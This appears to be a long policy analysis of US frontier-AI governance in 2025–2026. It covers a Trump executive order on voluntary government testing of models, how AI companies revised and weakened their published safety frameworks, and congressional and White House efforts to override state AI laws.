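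In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former official said that earlier government tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies. The new order was meant to let agencies take a model and test it themselves.

Officials had already dropped compulsory vetting by the time the draft leaked. This was a bigger retreat than any later change, but it does not count as late weakening because the main text was still open to revision.

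### The two texts side by side

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* includes the full draft that Trump declined to sign on 21 May, so anyone can compare it with the order he signed on 2 June.

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to a covered model | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
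| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Compulsory licensing | Section does not authorise it | Same words |
| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the NSA | Director of the NSA |
| Commerce Department's part | NIST's director consulted | Commerce secretary consulted, through NIST's director |
| Deadline for the testing framework | 60 days | 60 days |

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, also finds only two notable differences: the shorter access period and the mention of the commerce secretary. The other edits are small wording changes, such as "U.S. Government" becoming "Federal Government".

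The order counts the 30 days back from the day a developer plans to give the model to "trusted partners", which are outside organisations that get it early so they can repair their systems. Many news reports described the 30 days as coming before public release, which may be later. The words "up to" set a maximum but no minimum, so a company could give the government a single day under either text.

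The day before the planned signing, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the period as "at least 90 days". If that wording was exact, someone changed 90 days from a minimum to a maximum just before the draft leaked, which would have been a larger cut than the one from 90 days to 30. But it may have been a loose paraphrase, and without an earlier text, the leaked draft is the only safe baseline.

Companies had pushed for 14 days, according to press reports summarised in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). They had a reasonable case, because a company that takes part may release its model later than one that doesn't, and testers' time is limited. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. If six models arrived evenly over 90 days and each stayed for the full 90, testers would have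 about six to examine at any time. With 30 days, they would have about two. A 30-day period therefore gives the government less time with each model but may let it give each one more attention.

### Which companies opposed the draft

Reports agree that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to the order, but they disagree about the companies' role. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* cites people familiar with the matter who said Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House to call off the order. The Washington Post also reported last-minute calls from all three.

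Musk replied on X that this was false. He said he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after deciding not to sign. Meta said Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump only after the decision. The earlier Axios report placed all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but Trump also made his decision during that time, so the report does not show which came first.

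Musk denied knowing the text, and if that is true, he is unlikely to have lobbied against it. Meta's denial was narrower and disputed only the timing of one conversation. Semafor's sources also described an appeal to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office, and a company could have made that appeal without its chief executive calling the president.

Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers of the models in question, had indicated support for voluntary vetting, and Semafor's source also said that OpenAI supported the order. This is consistent with the push for 14 days, since a company could support the system and still ask for a shorter period. After the signing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step.

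Sacks opposed the draft, Anthropic and OpenAI broadly supported it, and the roles of Musk and Meta remain disputed. The claim that the tech industry killed the order is therefore wrong about at least two of the industry's largest AI companies.

Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. This may have made the signing easier to call off, but Trump himself said that he disliked parts of the text and thought it "could have been a blocker". The cut to 30 days suggests that his objection had some substance, but it was probably limited, since he accepted everything else within two weeks.

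### When the licensing clause appeared

The May draft and the signed order contain the same clause ruling out compulsory licensing, word for word. Lennett also noted that both texts contained it. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reported on the day of the signing that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for such language, but the clause was already in the text before the ceremony was cancelled.

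Both accounts can be true because Axios' source gave no date for the push. Sacks and Baasch may have asked for the clause while officials were still discussing compulsory vetting, or defended it later when someone wanted to remove it. But they cannot have added it between 21 May and 2 June.

Axios' source also credited Sacks with securing a voluntary framework, a limit to advanced models and a 30-day period, but only the 30-day period was missing from the May draft. Lobbyists have reason to claim concessions, and drafters have reason to grant them when they don't have to give anything up. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had perhaps won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed". Cooksey was comparing the signed order with the draft, and Sacks did much better if the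 comparison is with the compulsory vetting that some officials wanted in early May.

### Would voluntary review have become licensing?

Sacks accepted that models like Mythos raised legitimate concerns. But he said on his podcast in May that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping such models from the public. He suspected that "doomers" wanted to use Mythos to create a permanent new bureaucracy in Washington. Once the government had a test, a staff and a routine of seeing models before release, a later administration could make the process compulsory. American companies would then release their models more slowly, and China might catch up.

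The clause against licensing only partly addresses this. It applies to "this section" of the order, so a later president could issue a different order if an existing law supported it. Another clause leaves every agency's legal powers unchanged.

The Commerce Department used one of those powers on 12 June, ten days after the signing. It applied export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them from public access. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available.

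Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI had technically agreed to this, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The government approved a broad release on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model widely the next day. The Center for American Progress describes the result as licensing in all but name.

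Frazier and Rozenshtein had already answered Sacks in May. They argued that dropping the order would not keep the government away from AI models. Officials would keep getting access through back channels, on terms they set case by case, and a serious AI-enabled attack could then lead to rushed and much harsher rules. The treatment of Mythos and GPT-5.5 that spring already supported their argument.

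Sacks was right that voluntary cooperation could become close to asking permission. But the government used the export controls outside the voluntary process, which agencies had not yet designed, and could have done so without any order, so abandoning the order would not have prevented what he feared. Frazier and Rozenshtein described the alternative accurately, though the signed order has not yet provided the stable rules they hoped for either.

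The argument about China depends on how long a security test would delay a release, and nobody involved published an estimate. OpenAI's case gives a rough idea, since its broad release came thirteen days after the limited one. A delay of that length matters more if the American lead is small. Semafor called the lead "tenuous", but Trump described it to reporters as "very substantial", and if he was right, the country could wait a few weeks for a security test without losing its lead. The worry is strongest when delays are repeated. A developer that releases a model every two months and loses two weeks each time loses almost a quarter of the year, unless it can continue other work during the review.

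### A framework nobody can read

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to finish the secret test and the voluntary framework. A White House official told Axios that the framework was ready on time (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials showed the framework to a larger group of companies on 4 August, and those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

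The White House decided not to publish the framework. The order classifies the test itself for a good reason, because a published test of hacking ability could help a developer train a model to stay just below the limit. But the order does not classify the framework, which is supposed to cover how the government protects a company's secrets and helps choose the trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

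The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner wrote that it was unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether a participating company can still share a model with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests models.

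Some testing has taken place. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. But it did so before the framework was finished, so this is better evidence of existing cooperation than of the order's effect. In September the White House also obtained separate promises from AI companies. Trump called them "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they came with no means of enforcement.

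### Who checks the NSA

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but feared that a government could use the NSA's discretion over what the order covers against companies it is in dispute with. At the time, Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which includes the NSA.

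The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the work. These centres already hold the necessary security clearances and take no money from the developers they would assess. The paper also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This would take some more time, but a company left out could at least see why.

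A president could make both changes by executive order, but the next president could undo them just as easily. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to act instead. Unlike the June order, its proposal would give the government explicit power to stop a release, but it would also limit that power. A president could restrict a dangerous model only temporarily and would have to disclose the decision, which the company could challenge in court.

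Until then, the drafter of an order should turn any duty on companies into a regulation early in the president's term, and look for a statute that requires the agency to act. The terms of voluntary arrangements should be public. If officials shorten the access period in the unpublished framework to ten days, or drop a group of models from it, outsiders will have no earlier version to compare it with.

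## Making company safety commitments hold under competition

The White House has not published its framework for testing AI models, but the leading AI companies do publish their own. A safety framework sets out how a company will test its models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do about the results. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A typical promise is that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will add certain safeguards before releasing it.

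A company can change its safety commitments without outside approval. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reviews proposed changes, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

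Companies can change their safety commitments shortly before a release. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic said the dangers it had in mind were more likely to come from users getting around a model's safeguards than from theft. That may well be right, but outsiders had about a week to question it before the release.

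### What changed across twelve revisions

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions. The study traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, matching each to its counterpart in the next version. A change counted as material if it fell under at least one of the six codes used above for SB 53.

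About 540 of the commitments appeared in the earlier version of a pair, and 306 of them changed materially. In 75% of these changes, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is excluded.

The 75% does not include 173 new commitments. If all of those count as strengthening, weakenings make up just under half of the material changes. Every change also has equal weight in both figures, so adding a reporting template counts as much as dropping a promise to stop training.

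Zhu also checked whether companies had told readers about the changes. For eight of the twelve pairs, the company had published some account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. The other four were all revisions by Elon Musk's xAI, which published none. The eight pairs contained 392 material changes, this time counting additions. For 64% of those changes, a person reading only the company's account would not have learned that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

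In this sense, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings went unannounced. But many accounts give the general area of a change without its direction. If that counts as announcing the change, the overall unannounced share falls from 64% to 30%, and the rates for weakenings and strengthenings are almost the same (33% and 30%). Companies therefore often mention the area where they weakened something but leave out that it became weaker.

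| Company | Earlier commitment | Later version | In the company's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower | Yes |
| Microsoft | Discuss improving the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | Partly, as "adjusting the update cadence" |
| Google DeepMind | Danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, "e.g. 2x" | Same threshold without a number | Partly, as "sharpened" definitions |
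| OpenAI | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Outside testing at OpenAI's discretion | No |
| xAI | Deploy only if a model is dishonest less than half the time on a set test | No number | No account published |

### How far to trust the numbers

A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who had written the rules and held the hypothesis, settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the texts independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty changes. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had become weaker, but much less on whether the company had announced the change, so the 75% is more reliable than the 64%. Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies studied, though the results do not make it look good.

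The sample is also small, and two Anthropic revisions account for 103 of the 230 weakenings. The study covers only what companies wrote, and a company can continue a practice after deleting the promise or ignore a promise that remains in its policy.

An earlier assessment from the research group SaferAI supports the finding that some frameworks became weaker. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that better promises are possible.

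Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and changed the other to "we may notify". Google DeepMind had promised that it "will" update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, but changed "will" to "may". It also replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function". Zhu used some of these examples to calibrate the coding, so the two studies are not fully independent.

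Companies have also reversed promises outside their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all banned military uses of their models, then gradually dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026.

### A promise that stayed on paper

A safety commitment needs both intact wording and a way to check what the company does. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

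In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

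A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Some of the companies barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The study therefore can't show how many promises the companies broke. But the White House hadn't set up any way to monitor the commitments, so the public couldn't find out either.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

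In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that later versions, up to 2.2, kept this commitment.

Anthropic had already loosened the promise in October 2024, when it began allowing the chief executive and another officer to approve interim safeguards if the required ones were not ready. In its changelog, Anthropic described this version as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Zhu counts the change as an unannounced weakening, but that is debatable because the interim safeguards had to provide the same level of assurance as the required ones.

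On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise altogether. It argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

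Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

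Anthropic added other duties in exchange. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months and sets itself public safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". By its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met one of these goals almost three months early by building an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that the company had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought the promise was unbreakable. But the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, and by removing the promise in advance, Anthropic avoided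 having to show that rivals lacked them.

Competition also doesn't explain some of the smaller cuts. Anthropic had promised to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards than its basic ones. The same revision removed that promise, and Zhu found no mention of it in the company's account. Keeping a list would hardly have affected Anthropic's ability to compete.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

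In April 2025, OpenAI kept its safeguards but specified when it might lower them. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The changelog listed this under "clarify our focus on marginal risk", although it was a new exception. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon afterwards.

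To use the exception, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the adjustment. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

The last condition limits how far standards can fall. Suppose three developers all have this clause and a fourth releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. The three can weaken their own safeguards, but each must keep them stronger than the fourth's, so competition among the three can't push them below that level. The limit still depends on the least careful developer. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, so an outsider could object only after the announcement.

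A later test of the framework came from OpenAI's own model rather than a rival's. The 2025 text said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", its highest level of danger. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), although it had acted cautiously by pausing two weeks of training and keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold.

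### Does stopping alone reduce risk?

The companies' argument is strongest against a long pause by one developer. If four companies are a few months from developing the same dangerous ability and one stops for a year, the other three will still develop it, and the company that stopped will have less influence on what happens next.

Critics reply that each retreat makes the next one more likely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. Since 2025, Google DeepMind's framework has allowed comparisons with competitors to count in deployment decisions, which fits this concern. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, so weaker frameworks could also give lawmakers a lower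 starting point.

The Center for AI Safety also led a public statement against Anthropic, published in November 2026, the day before the company's shares went on sale. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while it "has quietly weakened its safety pledges". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development.

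Anthropic explained at length why it was removing the promise to pause, so "quietly" is the wrong word for that change. The word is fairer for other parts of the same revision. Zhu counted 86 material changes in it, and Anthropic's account did not mention 27 of them even in general terms.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the delay could be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory. News reports differ on whether Anthropic delayed the model's release or its training. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news.

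This suggests that a short delay need not ruin a company, although one day's share price is weak evidence and a year's pause could be very different. It also weakens the case for dropping every unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic could have promised a limited delay, say two months, whatever its rivals did. Amodei wants the law to impose a similar delay on everyone. The proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A rule for all developers would answer the objection to stopping alone, at least within the country that adopts it.

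### Showing every change

Zhu traced one Anthropic revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The revision came with a redline marking every edit, which showed all five. A reader who had only the company's other notes would have missed two of them or not known their direction.

But four of those five changes weakened Anthropic's commitments, so publishing a redline did not stop the company from weakening them. A redline also marks a changed duty the same way it marks a punctuation fix. And the company chooses when to publish one. Anthropic has done so for most revisions since May 2025, but not for version 3.0, its largest. That omission is partly excusable because version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, and a redline would have marked almost all of the text as changed. A list of the old commitments and what happened to each would have worked better.

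Readers should also save their own copies of the frameworks. Zhu found nine cases of a company replacing a file without changing its version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but in one, Meta narrowed its whole framework from models that match or exceed the best existing ones to only those that exceed them.

### Bringing in outsiders

Outside evaluators can find problems that a company would rather not see, but their access usually depends on the company. OpenAI promises outside testing of a model's abilities only if it thinks the release warrants testing, and only "when available and feasible". Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were safe.

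Since February 2026, Anthropic has also had to get a full outside review of some risk reports. A review is required when the report covers a model that could greatly speed up research and the published version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticism. They can't stop a release, and Anthropic decides whether the conditions for a review are met.

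Neither framework study gives an example of an outside evaluator preventing a company from weakening a promise. Companies can easily cut outside evaluation itself, as xAI did in its revision. It would probably protect other promises better if a law required it, or if the evaluator had a contract that the company could not end early.

### Tying promises to rivals

Conditions about rivals can make a promise more believable, because a company has less reason to abandon a promise that applies only when rivals' behavior makes it practical to keep. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors works this way. After four further revisions, the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, still included the appendix on competitors.

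That is weak evidence, since it is easy to leave a promise in place when nobody has had to keep it. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply. A better version would name a condition that outsiders can check, such as five named companies all having passed the same outside security audit. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards set relative to competitors can decline together, so such a promise also needs a minimum that doesn't depend on what competitors do.

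### Using the law

California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their frameworks, and companies that sign the EU's code must send each update to the AI Office. So far there is no sign that these duties have made changes easier to see. In the three pairs Zhu studied from before California's law took effect in January 2026, companies did not clearly identify 60% of material changes, compared with 67% in the five pairs from after that date. Eight pairs are too few to show whether the law had any effect.

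This is probably because developers can justify changing a framework without listing what they changed. Zhu proposes requiring them to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. This would take little extra work, because the people revising the text already know what they are changing.

Another gap is that a developer could act on a change before explaining it. It could drop a safeguard on 1 March, release a model without it on 2 March and publish its reasons at the end of the month. Anthropic's policy is stricter, requiring publication by the day a change takes effect. A law could go further and require notice, perhaps 60 days, before a weaker commitment takes effect, with an exception for emergencies. Employees, customers and regulators could then object while the old commitment was still in force.

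Making commitments legally binding can also make companies more careful about what they promise. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but not for writing a vague one. Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI says its voluntary framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", and those are probably the easiest to drop. When Anthropic moved its promises about security audits into its legal document, it replaced a detailed description of the audits with a general statement that it has its controls independently reviewed.

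Microsoft moved from six-monthly to yearly discussions, saying it was aligning with regulatory obligations. The EU's code asks for an assessment at least every twelve months, so the legal minimum seems to have become the company's new standard. A legislature that wants to preserve a better voluntary practice should therefore write it into law, rather than set a lower minimum and expect companies to stay above it.

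## Protecting state rules from being overridden by federal law

A state legislature can stop companies from dropping a safety practice by writing it into law, but Congress can then override that law. From May 2025, supporters of a single national policy repeatedly tried to get Congress to do so. The late pressure was on laws that already existed, which reverses the usual pattern. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals. The Trump administration had more success pressuring individual states.

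### A ban inside a budget bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans had 53. A budget bill can pass by simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, but the Byrd rule limits such a bill to budget matters. A plain ban on state laws is hard to present as a budget matter.

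Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. Reason describes a version under which the commerce secretary could withhold $500 million in new money from states that regulated AI models. The money was an addition to BEAD, a $42 billion federal programme that pays for internet connections. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the wording after the committee specified that the condition did not cover the whole programme. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, still said on 25 June that all $42 billion was at risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

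The dispute mattered because the two sums would put very different pressure on a state. Divided equally among fifty states, $500 million comes to $10 million each, which California could easily give up to keep its laws. The larger sum would come to $840 million each.

The rewrite got the ban past the Byrd rule but created new opponents. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators objected because their states had AI laws they valued and because the ban put popular internet grants at risk.

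### The compromise that collapsed

By late June the opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy. Hundreds of organisations signed letters against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became the central figure. Her state had passed a law protecting artists' voices and images from AI imitations, and she had said in May that Congress should not freeze such laws before replacing them, as IAPP reported.

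Blackburn then negotiated a compromise with Cruz that shortened the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, including ones on child safety. But Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) quotes a condition that general laws could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden". A law that makes chatbot companies check users' ages deliberately burdens them, so a company could have argued in court that the exemption did not cover it. Cantwell said the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers".

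By the evening of 30 June, Blackburn had abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell, Susan Collins and Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

The count exaggerates how unpopular the ban was. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) notes that Cruz himself voted to remove it. If all 47 Democrats and their allies opposed the ban, only four Republicans had to join them to remove it. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the remaining supporters probably expected to lose and saw no reason to defend the ban on record.

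Using reconciliation also hurt the ban. It let Cruz avoid the 60-vote requirement, but it let senators force votes on amendments, so he could not prevent a recorded vote on the provision. Republicans wanted the bill on Trump's desk by 4 July and could pass it just as well without the ban. Cruz also lacked the leverage that Governor Kathy Hochul had in New York, where she could threaten to leave the state with no AI law. If Cruz refused to compromise, the state laws would stay in place.

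### The defence bill

Republican leaders tried again to override state AI laws in November 2025, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). This time they sought to use the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members who opposed preemption would have had to vote against military funding to stop it.

Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters on 2 December that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) called this a defeat for a coalition of technology companies backed by the White House's AI adviser. The provision failed in private negotiations without a recorded vote, so it is harder to tell who stopped it. The 99 to 1 vote five months earlier probably made the provision less attractive.

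### What the December order could do

Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of their BEAD money not needed to build networks. Cruz had sought a similar funding condition from Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, wrote that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

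Agencies were slow to carry it out. The law firm Faegre Drinker wrote in spring 2026 that two agencies had missed their deadlines, leaving states unsure what to expect. On 1 July, one of them, the Federal Trade Commission, proposed a policy statement in which it argued that federal rules override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. A policy statement sets out how an agency reads the law, and courts don't have to agree.

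The administration could still help weaken state rules without winning a case. In xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the day the Justice Department joined the case, according to Jung in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). The court blocked enforcement within three days, and the legislature replaced the law before any judge ruled on its validity. The governor already wanted changes, so the lawsuit probably only sped them up.

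In Utah, the White House stopped HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that resembled California's SB 53 and added a child protection plan for popular chatbots. In a letter on 12 February 2026, the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. The letter was enough because the bill's opponents only had to prevent a vote.

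### Pressure through elections

Industry groups can also make sponsoring a state law politically risky, as with the advertising campaign against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

Four months after the White House letter, Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator in a primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Broadband Breakfast mentions no AI industry money in that race, and voters may have cared mostly about other things. Still, other Republican legislators can see that a colleague defied a Republican White House on AI safety and won easily.

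### The bills of 2026

The 2026 bills offered federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state ones, whereas the 2025 ban had offered almost nothing. The first was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June.

| Proposal | State rules it would override | What it would add | Latest known position |
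|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years, later five | No safety rules | Removed 1 July 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | Draft; its frontier rules became a separate bill |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Developers' duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | The same, plus emergency orders | In committee; sponsor wants to protect stricter state laws |
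| Anthropic's draft | Similar areas, plus state power to suspend a model | Outside evaluators, court orders against models | Company promised a revision in October |
| Senate talks | State AI laws, details unknown | Duty of care, power to block a release | No text published by mid-September |

The Great American AI Act's preemption drew the most criticism. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The bill would also have ended California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

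A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge other state laws in court. Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, thought this was a real danger. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he explains that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can predict how courts would read it. Rozen reports in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) that Anthropic had asked Congress on 10 June not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law.

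Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would preserve laws on how people use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the preemption clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But the clause forbids "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that its existing law isn't new. The summary mentions no expiry date, while the earlier draft's preemption would have ended after three years, so the bill may override fewer laws but for longer.

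The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. If that change holds, the bill, which originally overrode state frontier laws, would set a minimum that states could exceed.

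In the Senate, Cruz is negotiating with the majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their bill would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let companies challenge a blocked release in court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The two chambers could therefore enter final talks with very different texts.

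### Anthropic's draft

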